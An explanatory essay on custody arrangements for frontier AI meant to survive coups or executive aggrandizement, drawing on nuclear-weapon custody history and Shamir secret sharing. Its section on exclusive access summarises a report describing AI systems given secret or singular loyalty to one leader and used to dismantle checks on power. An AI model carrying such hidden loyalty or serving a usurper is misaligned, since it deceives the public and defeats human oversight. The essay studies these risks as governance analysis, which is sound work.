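# Custody arrangements for frontier AI that are meant to survive a change of regime in the state that holds it

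## What new rulers inherit when a state holds frontier AI

A custody arrangement for frontier AI is a set of legal rules and technical locks that determine who can run, copy or alter one of the world's most capable AI systems. A few companies in a few countries build these systems, and each company has to obey its government. When a change of government also changes the rules for choosing and checking rulers, a system built under one kind of ruler effectively passes to another kind. Custody design is an attempt to ensure in advance that the new rulers get less than full control. It is an open question whether anyone can do this, and whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

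### The pieces of a frontier system

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as newer models appear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines it more narrowly as the models trained with the most computing power so far, and notes that building them takes huge, expensive and visible infrastructure.

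The model itself is a list of numbers called *weights*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated training process sets the weights, and no engineer writes the model's behaviour by hand. Weights are a file that people can copy like any other. Anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model and retrain it.

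Whoever holds a copy of a model can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Open-weight models show this because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) explains that anyone can alter and deploy these models with hardly any supervision, and researchers have found that limited computing power is enough to adapt them for harmful uses in biology and hacking.

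*Compute* is the chips and data centres used to train and run models. The *holder* is the state, or the company under a state's jurisdiction, that has practical control of a frontier system. The *host state* is the one where the chips are located, whoever owns them. If a Californian company runs its model in a Norwegian data centre, the company is the holder and Norway is the host state. *Custody* is control over whether and how anyone can use a system. It differs from legal ownership, and the two can end up with different parties within an evening.

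On 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American developer of the Claude models received an export control directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic, which owned the models throughout, switched both off for everyone without trying to sort customers by nationality. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that European bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity agency received access to a frontier cybersecurity model on 2 June and lost it within the month.

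### What changes hands

A change of regime replaces the rules by which a country picks and checks its rulers, so an opposition party winning an election doesn't count. Coups, revolutions and executive aggrandizement do. In a coup, a small group, usually from the army or the existing elite, takes power by force or the threat of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a revolution, a mass movement from outside the state overthrows it. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on the office, often through steps that are each legal, and there may be no single day on which the regime changed.

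New rulers can gain control of a frontier system through possession of the chips and storage, through legal power to compel whoever runs it, through the staff who know how it works, and through the keys, meaning the passwords and cryptographic secrets that unlock the weights or authorise commands. No frontier system is known to have gone through a change of regime, so the entries below are inferences from how such changes tend to go.

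| Change of regime | Physical possession | Power to compel | Staff | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Immediate, wherever loyal troops reach the site | Claimed from the first day, shaky until courts and officials go along | Still at their desks, loyalties unknown | Those of officials who joined; pressure on the rest |
| Revolution | Late and patchy; sites may stand damaged or unguarded | Old laws may lapse before new ones work | Many flee or lose their posts | Some lost, some abroad |
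| Executive aggrandizement | Whatever the state already had | Complete, and formally valid | In place, with loyalists arriving one by one | Pass with the office |

Executive aggrandizement is the difficult case for custody arrangements. Coup plotters have to break in somewhere, and a key holder abroad could see that and react. A leader who has packed the courts and the regulator can obtain a model without a break-in, by issuing an official order that staff carry out lawfully.

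A 2026 dispute in the United States gives some idea of how far legal power reaches even while courts work normally. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed making the company provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Days later he designated the company a supply-chain risk instead, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked that designation as unlawful retaliation. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says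 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Lin also found that Anthropic has no back door into the copies of its models that run inside national security systems. If that is right, whoever commands those systems has the copies, and Anthropic can't disable them remotely. The appeals court's majority counted it in the Pentagon's favour that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to stop uses it objects to. A later government could easily make the same complaint about a lock whose key is held abroad.

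### What a designer can lock up

A custody arrangement could cover weights, chips, signing keys and training know-how, but some of these can be secured much more effectively than others.

Weights can be copied perfectly, and no later agreement can reliably recover a copy, so custody has to begin before anyone untrustworthy has one. Encryption helps because an encrypted file is useless without its key, and several parties can each hold part of that key. Theft by foreign spies is a separate problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the conclusion of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that stopping theft by determined states may be impossible without government assistance. Designers of a custody arrangement may therefore need help from the same government whose successors the arrangement has to keep out.

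Chips are bulky and countable and, unlike model weights, can't be sent electronically, so whoever controls the site where they are kept controls the chips. New rulers with plenty of chips but no weights can still run an open model or start training their own.

A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to mark a command or program as genuine. If a chip accepts only signed software, the key's owner decides what runs on it, even from another continent. Keys are tiny and easy to divide. But a key gives control only if the hardware reliably checks signatures, so a host state that can modify the chips may not need the key.

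Know-how is the hardest asset to keep from new rulers. It includes how to prepare the data, how to keep a very large training run from failing, and which of a hundred plausible methods actually work. Most of it sits in people's heads and in code they need every day, and nobody can encrypt knowledge while a research team is using it. The members of Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation for communications satellites, shared all their technical information. A reply in the discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AI version could share less, for instance by giving each founding member only an encrypted chunk of the weights. That would limit what foreign partners learn, but the holder's own engineers already know the methods and would live under the new rulers.

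Methods also leak or get rediscovered. Open models have trailed the closed frontier by only a few months, according to The Wire China. If AI systems become able to do AI research themselves, as Forethought expects, whoever has a working copy of the weights will have much of the know-how too.

Locking the weights away from new rulers who have chips and engineers mostly just delays them, because they can train a replacement. How much the delay is worth depends on what they would have done with the system in the meantime.

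### Seizure and blocking

A custody design can fail in two opposite ways. Hostile parties can control enough shares, chips or votes to use the system (*seizure*), or they can withhold enough shares or votes to stop legitimate use (*blocking*).

Suppose five countries each hold one share of the key to a model, and any three shares unlock it. Three captured governments are then enough to seize the model, and any three governments can block access by refusing, because the remaining two shares are not enough. If the members require all five shares to guard against seizure, an attacker has to capture every government, but any single member can block access by withholding its share.

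If a threshold rule lets any *k* of *n* key holders act together, but no fewer, seizure takes *k* hostile holders and blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed set of holders, making seizure require one more hostile holder means blocking requires one fewer. Adding holders raises the total, but it also adds governments that might become hostile.

The arithmetic doesn't account for how people behave. A government that depends on the model for its defence, and knows that one unfriendly partner can freeze it, has a strong reason to keep an unlocked spare copy. Anyone who seizes that copy needs no shares to use it, so too much protection against seizure can lead to seizure.

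### Why exclusive access makes a takeover easier

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and a regime can fall if enough of them refuse to cooperate at the same time. Forethought's coup report argues that AI would remove this dependence if it surpassed top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

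The first is singular loyalty. Institutions could replace human staff, who might refuse some orders, with AI systems that obey one leader. This could happen without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy autonomous robots during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority when the two conflict.

Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI project could train a model to serve them covertly while it appears to serve everyone, then have it build the same loyalty into its successors.

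The last is exclusive access, where a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs keep rising, the first project to automate its own research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge the leading projects into one on security grounds. Inside a project, executives and senior officials can demand unrestricted use while everyone else's access shrinks.

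Forethought also describes a scenario in which a head of state, citing national security, puts all frontier development under a new agency and gets personal use of an enormous AI workforce skilled in law, persuasion and political strategy. His party wins by landslides. He has opponents watched and selectively prosecuted, stages a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames it on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without serious opposition. Much of this needs no new legal authority, because governments often have powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour can do that work.

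The strong version of this argument assumes capabilities well beyond those of April 2025, when Forethought published its report, and Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when they will arrive. Its scenarios are illustrative and not based on actual cases. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that a leader with sole access to AI that can work as a first-rate strategist, lawyer and hacker is better placed to dismantle checks on their power than a leader whose opponents have the same help. This requires unequal access to AI, but not necessarily superintelligence.

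Shared custody most directly addresses exclusive access. It can also help against singular loyalty, since new rulers who can't unlock the weights can't retrain the model to obey them. It does nothing against a secret loyalty already in the model, and locking the weights would preserve that loyalty.

Forethought proposes a range of safeguards, including usage rules, audits and wider sharing of access. Its report's summary acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to power, while the main text says "some". Forethought still expects the safeguards to cut the risk substantially, because other powerful actors would resist the removal of certain safeguards and many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when an opening appears. The report cites the terms of service in a government's contracts with AI companies as one safeguard that the government can't undo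 alone.

The Pentagon dispute was an early test of that example, with mixed results. Anthropic kept its terms, but the government stopped buying and imposed penalties, one set of which an appeals court did not block. Even Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor. A contractual limit therefore holds only until a rival supplies a comparable model without it. The case for custody outside the state, which would give part of the control to people the new ruler can neither dismiss nor arrest, starts from this weakness.

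### Where things stand in late 2026

As of mid-November 2026, no frontier system is publicly known to be under shared custody of this kind, though governments have been signing documents on related subjects. On 15 November, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on AI supply chains. The declaration covers theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and the protection of ports, energy and networks. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) adds that an emergency mechanism for Washington and Beijing to notify each other of serious AI incidents, under discussion since September, is not yet working.

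The White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary joint commitment, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, treats as a path toward self-regulation. Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members in September to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, and the call is not binding.

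The companies' own plans centre on testing. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body with Washington's backing that would examine models up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that critics quickly objected that this leaves the American government in control. The objection is close to decisive for a change of regime in the United States, because new rulers in Washington would inherit the government's influence over the testing body.

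Researchers have proposed going further. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries that lead neither the American nor the Chinese camp, develop frontier AI jointly, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue for a multinational partnership based on Europe's experience in June. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes pairing binding rules on extreme risks with promises of access for countries without frontier developers.

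The proposal closest to shared custody is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. It has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically feasible. Decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of the members, so six governments could unlock the model and four could keep it locked. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The stated purpose of the divided weights and the kill switches is to guard against American defection, for example the US government taking full control of the data centres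 once AGI exists. The United States would still hold 52% of the votes and decide most ordinary questions by itself, which Forethought concedes to make the project more feasible. The note appeared in January as work in progress, and its author did not plan to take that line of research further.

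## How nuclear weapons were guarded against coups and unreliable hosts

The United States has stored nuclear bombs in Turkey since February 1959, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. Turkish officers overthrew their government in 1960 and 1980, and tried again in 2016. Frontier AI has no such history yet, so nuclear custody is the best evidence available on whether locks, guards and agreements hold when someone attempts a coup.

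### Guards, codes and pilots

The basic protection at the weapon itself is the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and any critical step requires two authorised people who each know the task well enough to spot a wrong move by the other. This protects against one guard who is disturbed, bribed or under threat, but not against two who act together. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), written by an official who toured allied bases that April, reports that allied personnel in Europe worked so closely with the weapons that they helped enforce the rule on the Americans.

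A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described the first version in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. Where engineers couldn't easily fit one, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in self-destructing safes. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* (1961) that custodians would receive the number only when someone authorised firing.

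Early permissive action links (PALs) took four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations. A thief trying one every five seconds would get through them all in about 14 hours. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists later types with six or twelve digits that lock up after a limited number of tries, so a thief has to bypass the mechanism instead of guessing the code. The computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end", but how hard it really is remains secret.

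NATO nuclear sharing adds a division between the weapon and the aircraft that would carry it. Majnemer, in *A Nuclear Veto?*, counts about 100 American bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States has custody of all of them, and each has a PAL. If NATO decided to use one, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The Nuclear Planning Group, in which every NATO member except France sits, approves the mission. The American president and the British prime minister authorise it.
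2. The American custodians receive the code, unlock the bomb and release it to an aircrew.
3. The crew takes off. At some bases the crew and aircraft belong to the host country, at others to the United States.
4. Other allies provide tankers, reconnaissance and attacks on enemy air defences.

| Party | What it controls | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Guards, codes, release of the bomb | Any use of the bombs | A host that closes its airspace or blocks the base |
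| Host whose own pilots fly | Aircraft, crews, territory | Delivery by its own aircraft | Americans withholding the bombs and using their own aircraft, unless it obstructs them |
| Host where Americans fly | Territory and airspace | Flights, if it is willing to obstruct American forces | Use, if it isn't |
| Other NATO members | A say in the planning group, support aircraft | Formal NATO approval, their own support | The United States acting alone |

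Italy falls into both host categories. Its own aircraft would carry the 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi, while American aircraft would carry the 20 to 30 at Aviano.

Hosts have often had a stronger veto on paper than in practice. In 1962 Italy obtained a written promise that the weapons on its soil would be used only if both governments agreed. But only the Jupiters, medium-range missiles based there from 1960 to 1963, had a physical dual-key system, in which an Italian officer and an American officer each held a key. Both keys were needed to launch, so either government could block a launch. For all other American weapons in the country, Italy had to trust the promise. Lester Pearson, then Canada's opposition leader, told Canadians in 1963 that a Canadian finger would be "on the safety catch". But as Majnemer recounts, the procedures that Ottawa agreed to two years later let an American-Canadian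 air defence commander skip Canadian approval in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack on an ally.

British prime ministers had written understandings with American presidents about consultation before nuclear use. The National Security Archive found that the British routinely asked to renew them whenever either country changed leaders, and that the Americans wanted loose wording to keep their freedom of action. A promise of this kind is uncertain after a change of leader until the new leader renews it.

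### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

At first, American warheads in Europe sat in bunkers that only Americans guarded, and they would leave only if fighting broke out. This began to change around 1960. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, OpEdNews' reprint of the Archive's notes, newer weapons had to be ready so quickly that crews attached them to foreign aircraft on alert or mounted them on missiles at the launch site. Late that year Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw armed German fighter-bombers at an airbase. Gizmodo's *American Scientists Advised Guards to Shoot at Nukes* recounts that he advised the American guard to shoot at the weapons if the guard feared that someone was about to misuse them.

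Agnew was travelling with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme. The committee's staff told the State Department that the leaders of an army coup might seize a badly protected weapon and use it to threaten rival forces or the existing government. They called this "a real threat in Turkey". They said that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country during the 1960 coup. Norstad denied it and said officers had only checked that their routine evacuation plans were up to date.

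Even earlier, a State Department planner, Henry Owen, had warned in a top-secret memo that once Jupiter missiles were in Turkey, the United States could not easily take them back if an irresponsible government came to power there. The two countries signed the missile agreement anyway, in October 1959.

At a closed session in September 1962, Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained on its behalf that American control of the weapons on allied bases was "token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He argued that American law required possession, and that possession was a fiction for bombs already on allied alert aircraft. He wanted an electronic lock under American control in case of a "Colonel's Revolt". He also worried about France, where gunmen had just shot up President de Gaulle's car. Holifield said nobody knew who might take over after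 de Gaulle, so any nuclear arrangement with France had to look beyond his time in power. Designers of custody arrangements for AI face the same problem, which Holifield raised about a democratic ally.

Kennedy had similar doubts. The National Security Archive reports that he wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", and that he stopped sending more until plans for locks were under way. He let the shipments resume in spring 1962. By then about 500 warheads had gone to Europe, and *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) puts the number planned for allied forces at roughly 1,580 by July. The conditions were that Turkish strike aircraft would get no warheads for the time being and that the Jupiters would get locks first. But Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric admitted that the new warheads would go out before the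 locks were ready.

Wiesner sent Kennedy his memo on 29 May. It set out four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. Stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirement of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make sure that an organised group or foreign power that seized a weapon could not use it.

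Wiesner thought existing measures already protected, at least partly, against a disturbed individual. Holifield most wanted protection against seizure, but Wiesner told Kennedy that no lock could fully provide it until engineers had built weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. The locks Kennedy was about to buy therefore could not guarantee that protection.

The locks were still worth having. A year earlier, the State Department lawyer John Pender had pointed out that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main motive for it, according to OpEdNews. A coup leader with a locked bomb has something to bargain with and perhaps some nuclear material, but he can't threaten to detonate it immediately.

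Wiesner offered five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter warheads and the bombs for allied planes on alert. On 6 June Kennedy chose the widest, which put locks on every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces, including those in Britain and on carriers in European waters. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million, and Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority in March 1963.

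The objections came from people who supported locks on allied weapons. Holifield saw no reason to put them on weapons that Americans alone held. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that a nuclear explosion might destroy a headquarters before it could send the codes, leaving American troops with useless weapons. Communications were already poor, and one base that committee members visited relied on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. The trade-off between seizure and blocking applies here too, because locks that protect weapons from seizure also make it possible for an enemy attack or a broken phone line to block their authorized use.

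Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the code, so in an emergency headquarters could give it to the custodian at the weapon and return to the old arrangement. That meets Lemnitzer's objection, but the lock's protection then depends on the decision about who gets the code. The Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon that infantry carried near the front, also turned out to be too light for the available locks, though front-line troops were among the most likely to lose a weapon to an attacker.

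The Cuban missile crisis began that October, before the plan was complete. Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiters in Turkey and that their crews would fire back without asking him. His chiefs objected to repeating an order they considered already clear, but he insisted. The resulting order, reproduced in History News Network's *October 22*, made American custodians in Turkey and Italy the backup to the lock. They were to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the president's authorisation.

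### Greece and Turkey in 1974

In July 1974 Greece and Turkey, which both hosted American nuclear weapons, nearly went to war. The Greek military junta staged a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island on 20 July, and within days the junta collapsed. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, by telephone that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". No official count of the weapons is public.

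Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February 1975 because Turkey had used American arms in its invasion of Cyprus. Turkey retaliated by closing most American installations. By August the White House was worried enough about the American nuclear weapons in Turkey to discuss removing them. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger suggested telling the Turks that there had been some "mistake" and then flying the weapons out, according to the record in the National Security Archive. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said a couple of Turks had wandered into what were presumably the storage areas. He said the American officer in charge had discretion to start shooting if he lost contact with the outside world, and he wanted to limit that discretion to an obvious raid.

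Turkey made no move against the weapons, and the embargo ended in 1978. Greece is no longer a host. In the 1975 discussion, parts of which are still secret, the locks seem to have done little to reassure officials. More than a decade after Kennedy's order, the defence secretary's instinct was still to get the weapons out of the country.

### Incirlik in July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik, the airbase in southern Turkey where American nuclear bombs are stored, refuelled the plotters' jets. The government arrested the base's Turkish commander, closed the airspace around it and cut its outside electricity for about a week, so the Americans ran the base on generators. Outside experts estimated that its vaults held about 50 bombs, and there is no public sign that anyone tried to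 reach them.

The United States kept custody of the bombs, but their location in Turkey created a problem that no code could fix. Turkey doesn't let the United States station nuclear-capable aircraft permanently at Incirlik, so American planes would have had to fly in to collect the bombs. While the airspace was closed, an evacuation like the one Schlesinger had proposed would have required permission from a government in the middle of a coup attempt, or a decision to fly without it. Guards could have protected the vaults for a while, but they had no independent way to take the weapons home.

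Washington announced no change in custody afterwards. The Archive still put the number at 50 in October 2019. Majnemer gives a more recent estimate of 20 to 30. Outside estimates are uncertain, though, and the lower number is not proof that the coup attempt led to a withdrawal.

### Moscow in August 1991

In the Soviet Union the danger came from inside the government that owned the weapons, rather than from the host as in Greece and Turkey. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they announced that he was too ill to govern. The Soviet command system had three briefcases for authorising nuclear use, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters. The officers who carried Gorbachev's briefcase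 lost their connection and went back to Moscow with it.

For about three days, the lawful president could not authorise the use of some 30,000 warheads, and the men deposing him held at least part of the system for doing so. Nobody is known to have tried to use a weapon. By some accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy had privately agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. If so, the protection came from officers who were prepared to disobey. A lock could not have provided it, because a lock opens to the correct code no matter who enters it.

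The coup collapsed on 21 August. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take its bombers off alert, and Gorbachev answered with cuts of his own. By May 1992 the Soviet tactical weapons outside Russia had been moved there, and by the end of 1996 so had the strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The main response to the breakdown was to keep fewer weapons in fewer places under one government. That reduced the number of possible new owners but increased dependence on whoever ruled Russia.

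### South Africa dismantles its bombs

South Africa avoided the custody problem by getting rid of the weapons. It had built six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ended the programme, and engineers took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. Nelson Mandela won the country's first election open to all races in April 1994.

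De Klerk said the threat had gone because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Many observers suspect that he also didn't want the African National Congress to inherit a bomb. The new government inherited no weapons, but it did inherit their highly enriched uranium, by then under international inspection, and many of the people who knew how to build them.

Destruction needs no partners and no lock that has to last for decades, but it works only if the current rulers are willing and act in time. De Klerk acted while he still had full control, after deciding that the bombs were of little use to him. A government in an AI race would be giving up a system it relies on every day while its rivals kept theirs. A ruler who plans to dismantle the constitution himself has no reason to delete a tool that would help him do it.

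### The person who holds the code

The two-person rule restrains guards, PALs restrain thieves and troops, and American custody restrains the host, but none of these protections restrains the head of the state that owns the weapons. War on the Rocks describes the American safeguards as focused on preventing use before the president authorises it. Once he does, the same system exists to carry out the order. None of Wiesner's four aims was to keep the code from a president who should not have it.

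The law that troubled Kennedy had the same limit. It restricted foreign access to nuclear weapons but left the president's own control of them largely alone. The president could not transfer them to allies in peacetime unless a treaty or a vote of both houses of Congress allowed it. But he could decide in advance that an American commander might release them in certain circumstances, as Taylor explained in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy*.

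A PAL-style lock on an AI model would let an American company keep the model in a Norwegian data centre without Norway being able to run it. If the American regime changed, the lock would work just as well for the new rulers, since nobody at the foreign site could run the model against their wishes.

The Jupiter missiles come closer to what a custody designer needs, because their owner could not fire them without a key held by a foreigner. But that veto covered only the missiles in Italy, and an American president who wanted to launch without Italy's consent had bombers, submarines and missiles elsewhere. The owner of an AI model could get around a foreign key in the same way by keeping a spare copy at home.

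### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

Guards can count the bombs in a vault, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the custodian may never know. This makes removal, the most dependable remedy in the nuclear cases, less dependable for AI. If Schlesinger had flown the bombs out of Turkey, Turkey would have had none. A company that wipes its weights from a foreign data centre can't be sure that the host didn't save a copy the week before, and a government that deletes its own model, as de Klerk scrapped his bombs, can't be sure that its staff didn't keep one.

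Copying also changes what a lock has to withstand. Twelve digits are enough for a PAL because the switch shuts down after a few wrong guesses. No such lockout stops an attacker who has a copy of an encrypted file, and he can use as many computers as he likes. At a billion guesses a second, he would get through all one trillion twelve-digit codes in under 17 minutes. Ordinary encryption solves this with keys far too long to guess, but a key that leaks later will open every copy made earlier.

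In one respect, AI ought to be easier to control than a bomb. A bomb does its damage in an instant, and its PAL can't prevent that once the custodian has entered the code and the aircraft has left. Model weights are useful only while they are running, so a lock on them could require fresh permission from partners every day or every hour. The partners could withhold it if they learned of a coup.

That advantage lasts only while the weights stay on hardware that checks for permission, and ordinary use puts them at risk in a way that storage doesn't. American custodians have kept bombs locked up for decades without using one in war, but chips must work with decrypted weights to run a model, often all day and in a building that someone else may control. Refusing permission is also more disruptive. Keeping a bomb locked in peacetime stops no one's work, whereas a hospital or ministry that depends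 on a model would notice within minutes if permission were refused. An AI custodian would therefore have to worry every working day about the kind of lock failure that Lemnitzer feared during a nuclear war.

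## Dividing the keys among several parties

Two keys were enough for the Jupiter missiles in Italy because only two governments had to agree. An AI model might have nine key holders and a rule that any six of them can act, and metal locks are impractical for rules like that. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

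Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, devised *secret sharing*, which uses arithmetic instead of locks. It turns a secret number into *n* shares. Any *k* shares are enough to recover the secret exactly, but *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it, however much computing power their holders have.

### How a secret splits into shares

Two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. In general, *k* points determine a polynomial curve whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. Shamir puts the secret where the curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point on the curve.

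Suppose the secret is 5 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two more numbers at random, say 4 and 2, and writes

q(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x²

The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, here 17, as hours do on a clock, so only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. Holder 1 gets q(1) = 11. Holder 2 gets 4, the remainder when q(2) = 21 is divided by 17. The other three get 1, 2 and 7.

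If holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, finding the curve through their points comes down to one line of arithmetic:

secret = 3 × (share 1) − 3 × (share 2) + (share 3) = 33 − 12 + 1 = 22, which leaves 5

If holder 3 stays away, the other two can work out only that the secret is 4 plus holder 3's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely and the two holders have learned nothing about which is correct. A real scheme works the same way with numbers about 78 digits long.

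### From a shared key to a locked model

Each of Shamir's shares is as long as the secret itself. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, so sharing it directly among nine parties would mean nine files of two terabytes. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes. It makes more sense to encrypt the model once and share the key:

1. Software encrypts the weights with a random key.
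2. A device splits the key into nine shares, sends one to each holder and erases the key.
3. When the members want to run the model, six holders send their shares to a secure machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights.
4. The machine erases the key again.

Tools for the first step exist. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that encrypts each matrix of weights under its own key, so someone who copies the file can't load the model without the keys.

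The second step may not secure the weights, because whoever creates the key could keep a copy and the engineers who trained the model may have the unencrypted original. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test a model on those chips but couldn't use it elsewhere until an oversight body released a key. Several parties might have to authorise the release jointly. The third step leaves readable weights inside a working machine, where dividing the key doesn't protect them.

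Splitting the model itself among the parties protects it less than splitting the key. Someone with five of the six shares they need learns nothing about the key, but someone with five-sixths of a model might be able to repair it with more training. Martic, Leike and Trask (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, removed parts of image-recognition and game-playing models and measured how much training it took to restore their performance. The difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing weights than on how many were missing. They concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive. New rulers who have captured a national data centre may be able to do that training anyway.

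Later work tries to make the pieces harder to exploit. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) withholds a small set of the most influential weights as the key, but doesn't analyze sharing that key under a threshold rule. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), the pieces change over time so that pieces stolen at different moments don't fit together. In the basic version of splitting, each party holds weights that nobody else has, so any one party can stop the model from running properly.

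The parties can also, in principle, compute with a model while it stays in shares. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes splitting each weight among the parties, who then run the model together using secure multi-party computation, so that nobody would see the whole model. But Martic and colleagues judged in 2018 that this required too much computation and communication to be feasible for training large neural networks.

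*Threshold signatures* solve a narrower problem, which is that rebuilding a divided key to sign something puts the whole key on one machine. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally, three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs, and destroys the key. With a threshold signature, each holder signs separately with their own share and anyone can combine the results, so the key doesn't have to be rebuilt for signing.

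The small example shows why this works. Suppose a signature were just the key multiplied by the message, and the message were 2. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would each double their shares, getting 22, 8 and 2, and combine them with the same formula as before: 66 − 24 + 2 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. That is 5 × 2, the correct signature, and nobody had to rebuild the key. In this example anyone could divide 10 by 2 to discover the key, so real schemes use arithmetic in which multiplying is easy but nobody knows a practical way to divide.

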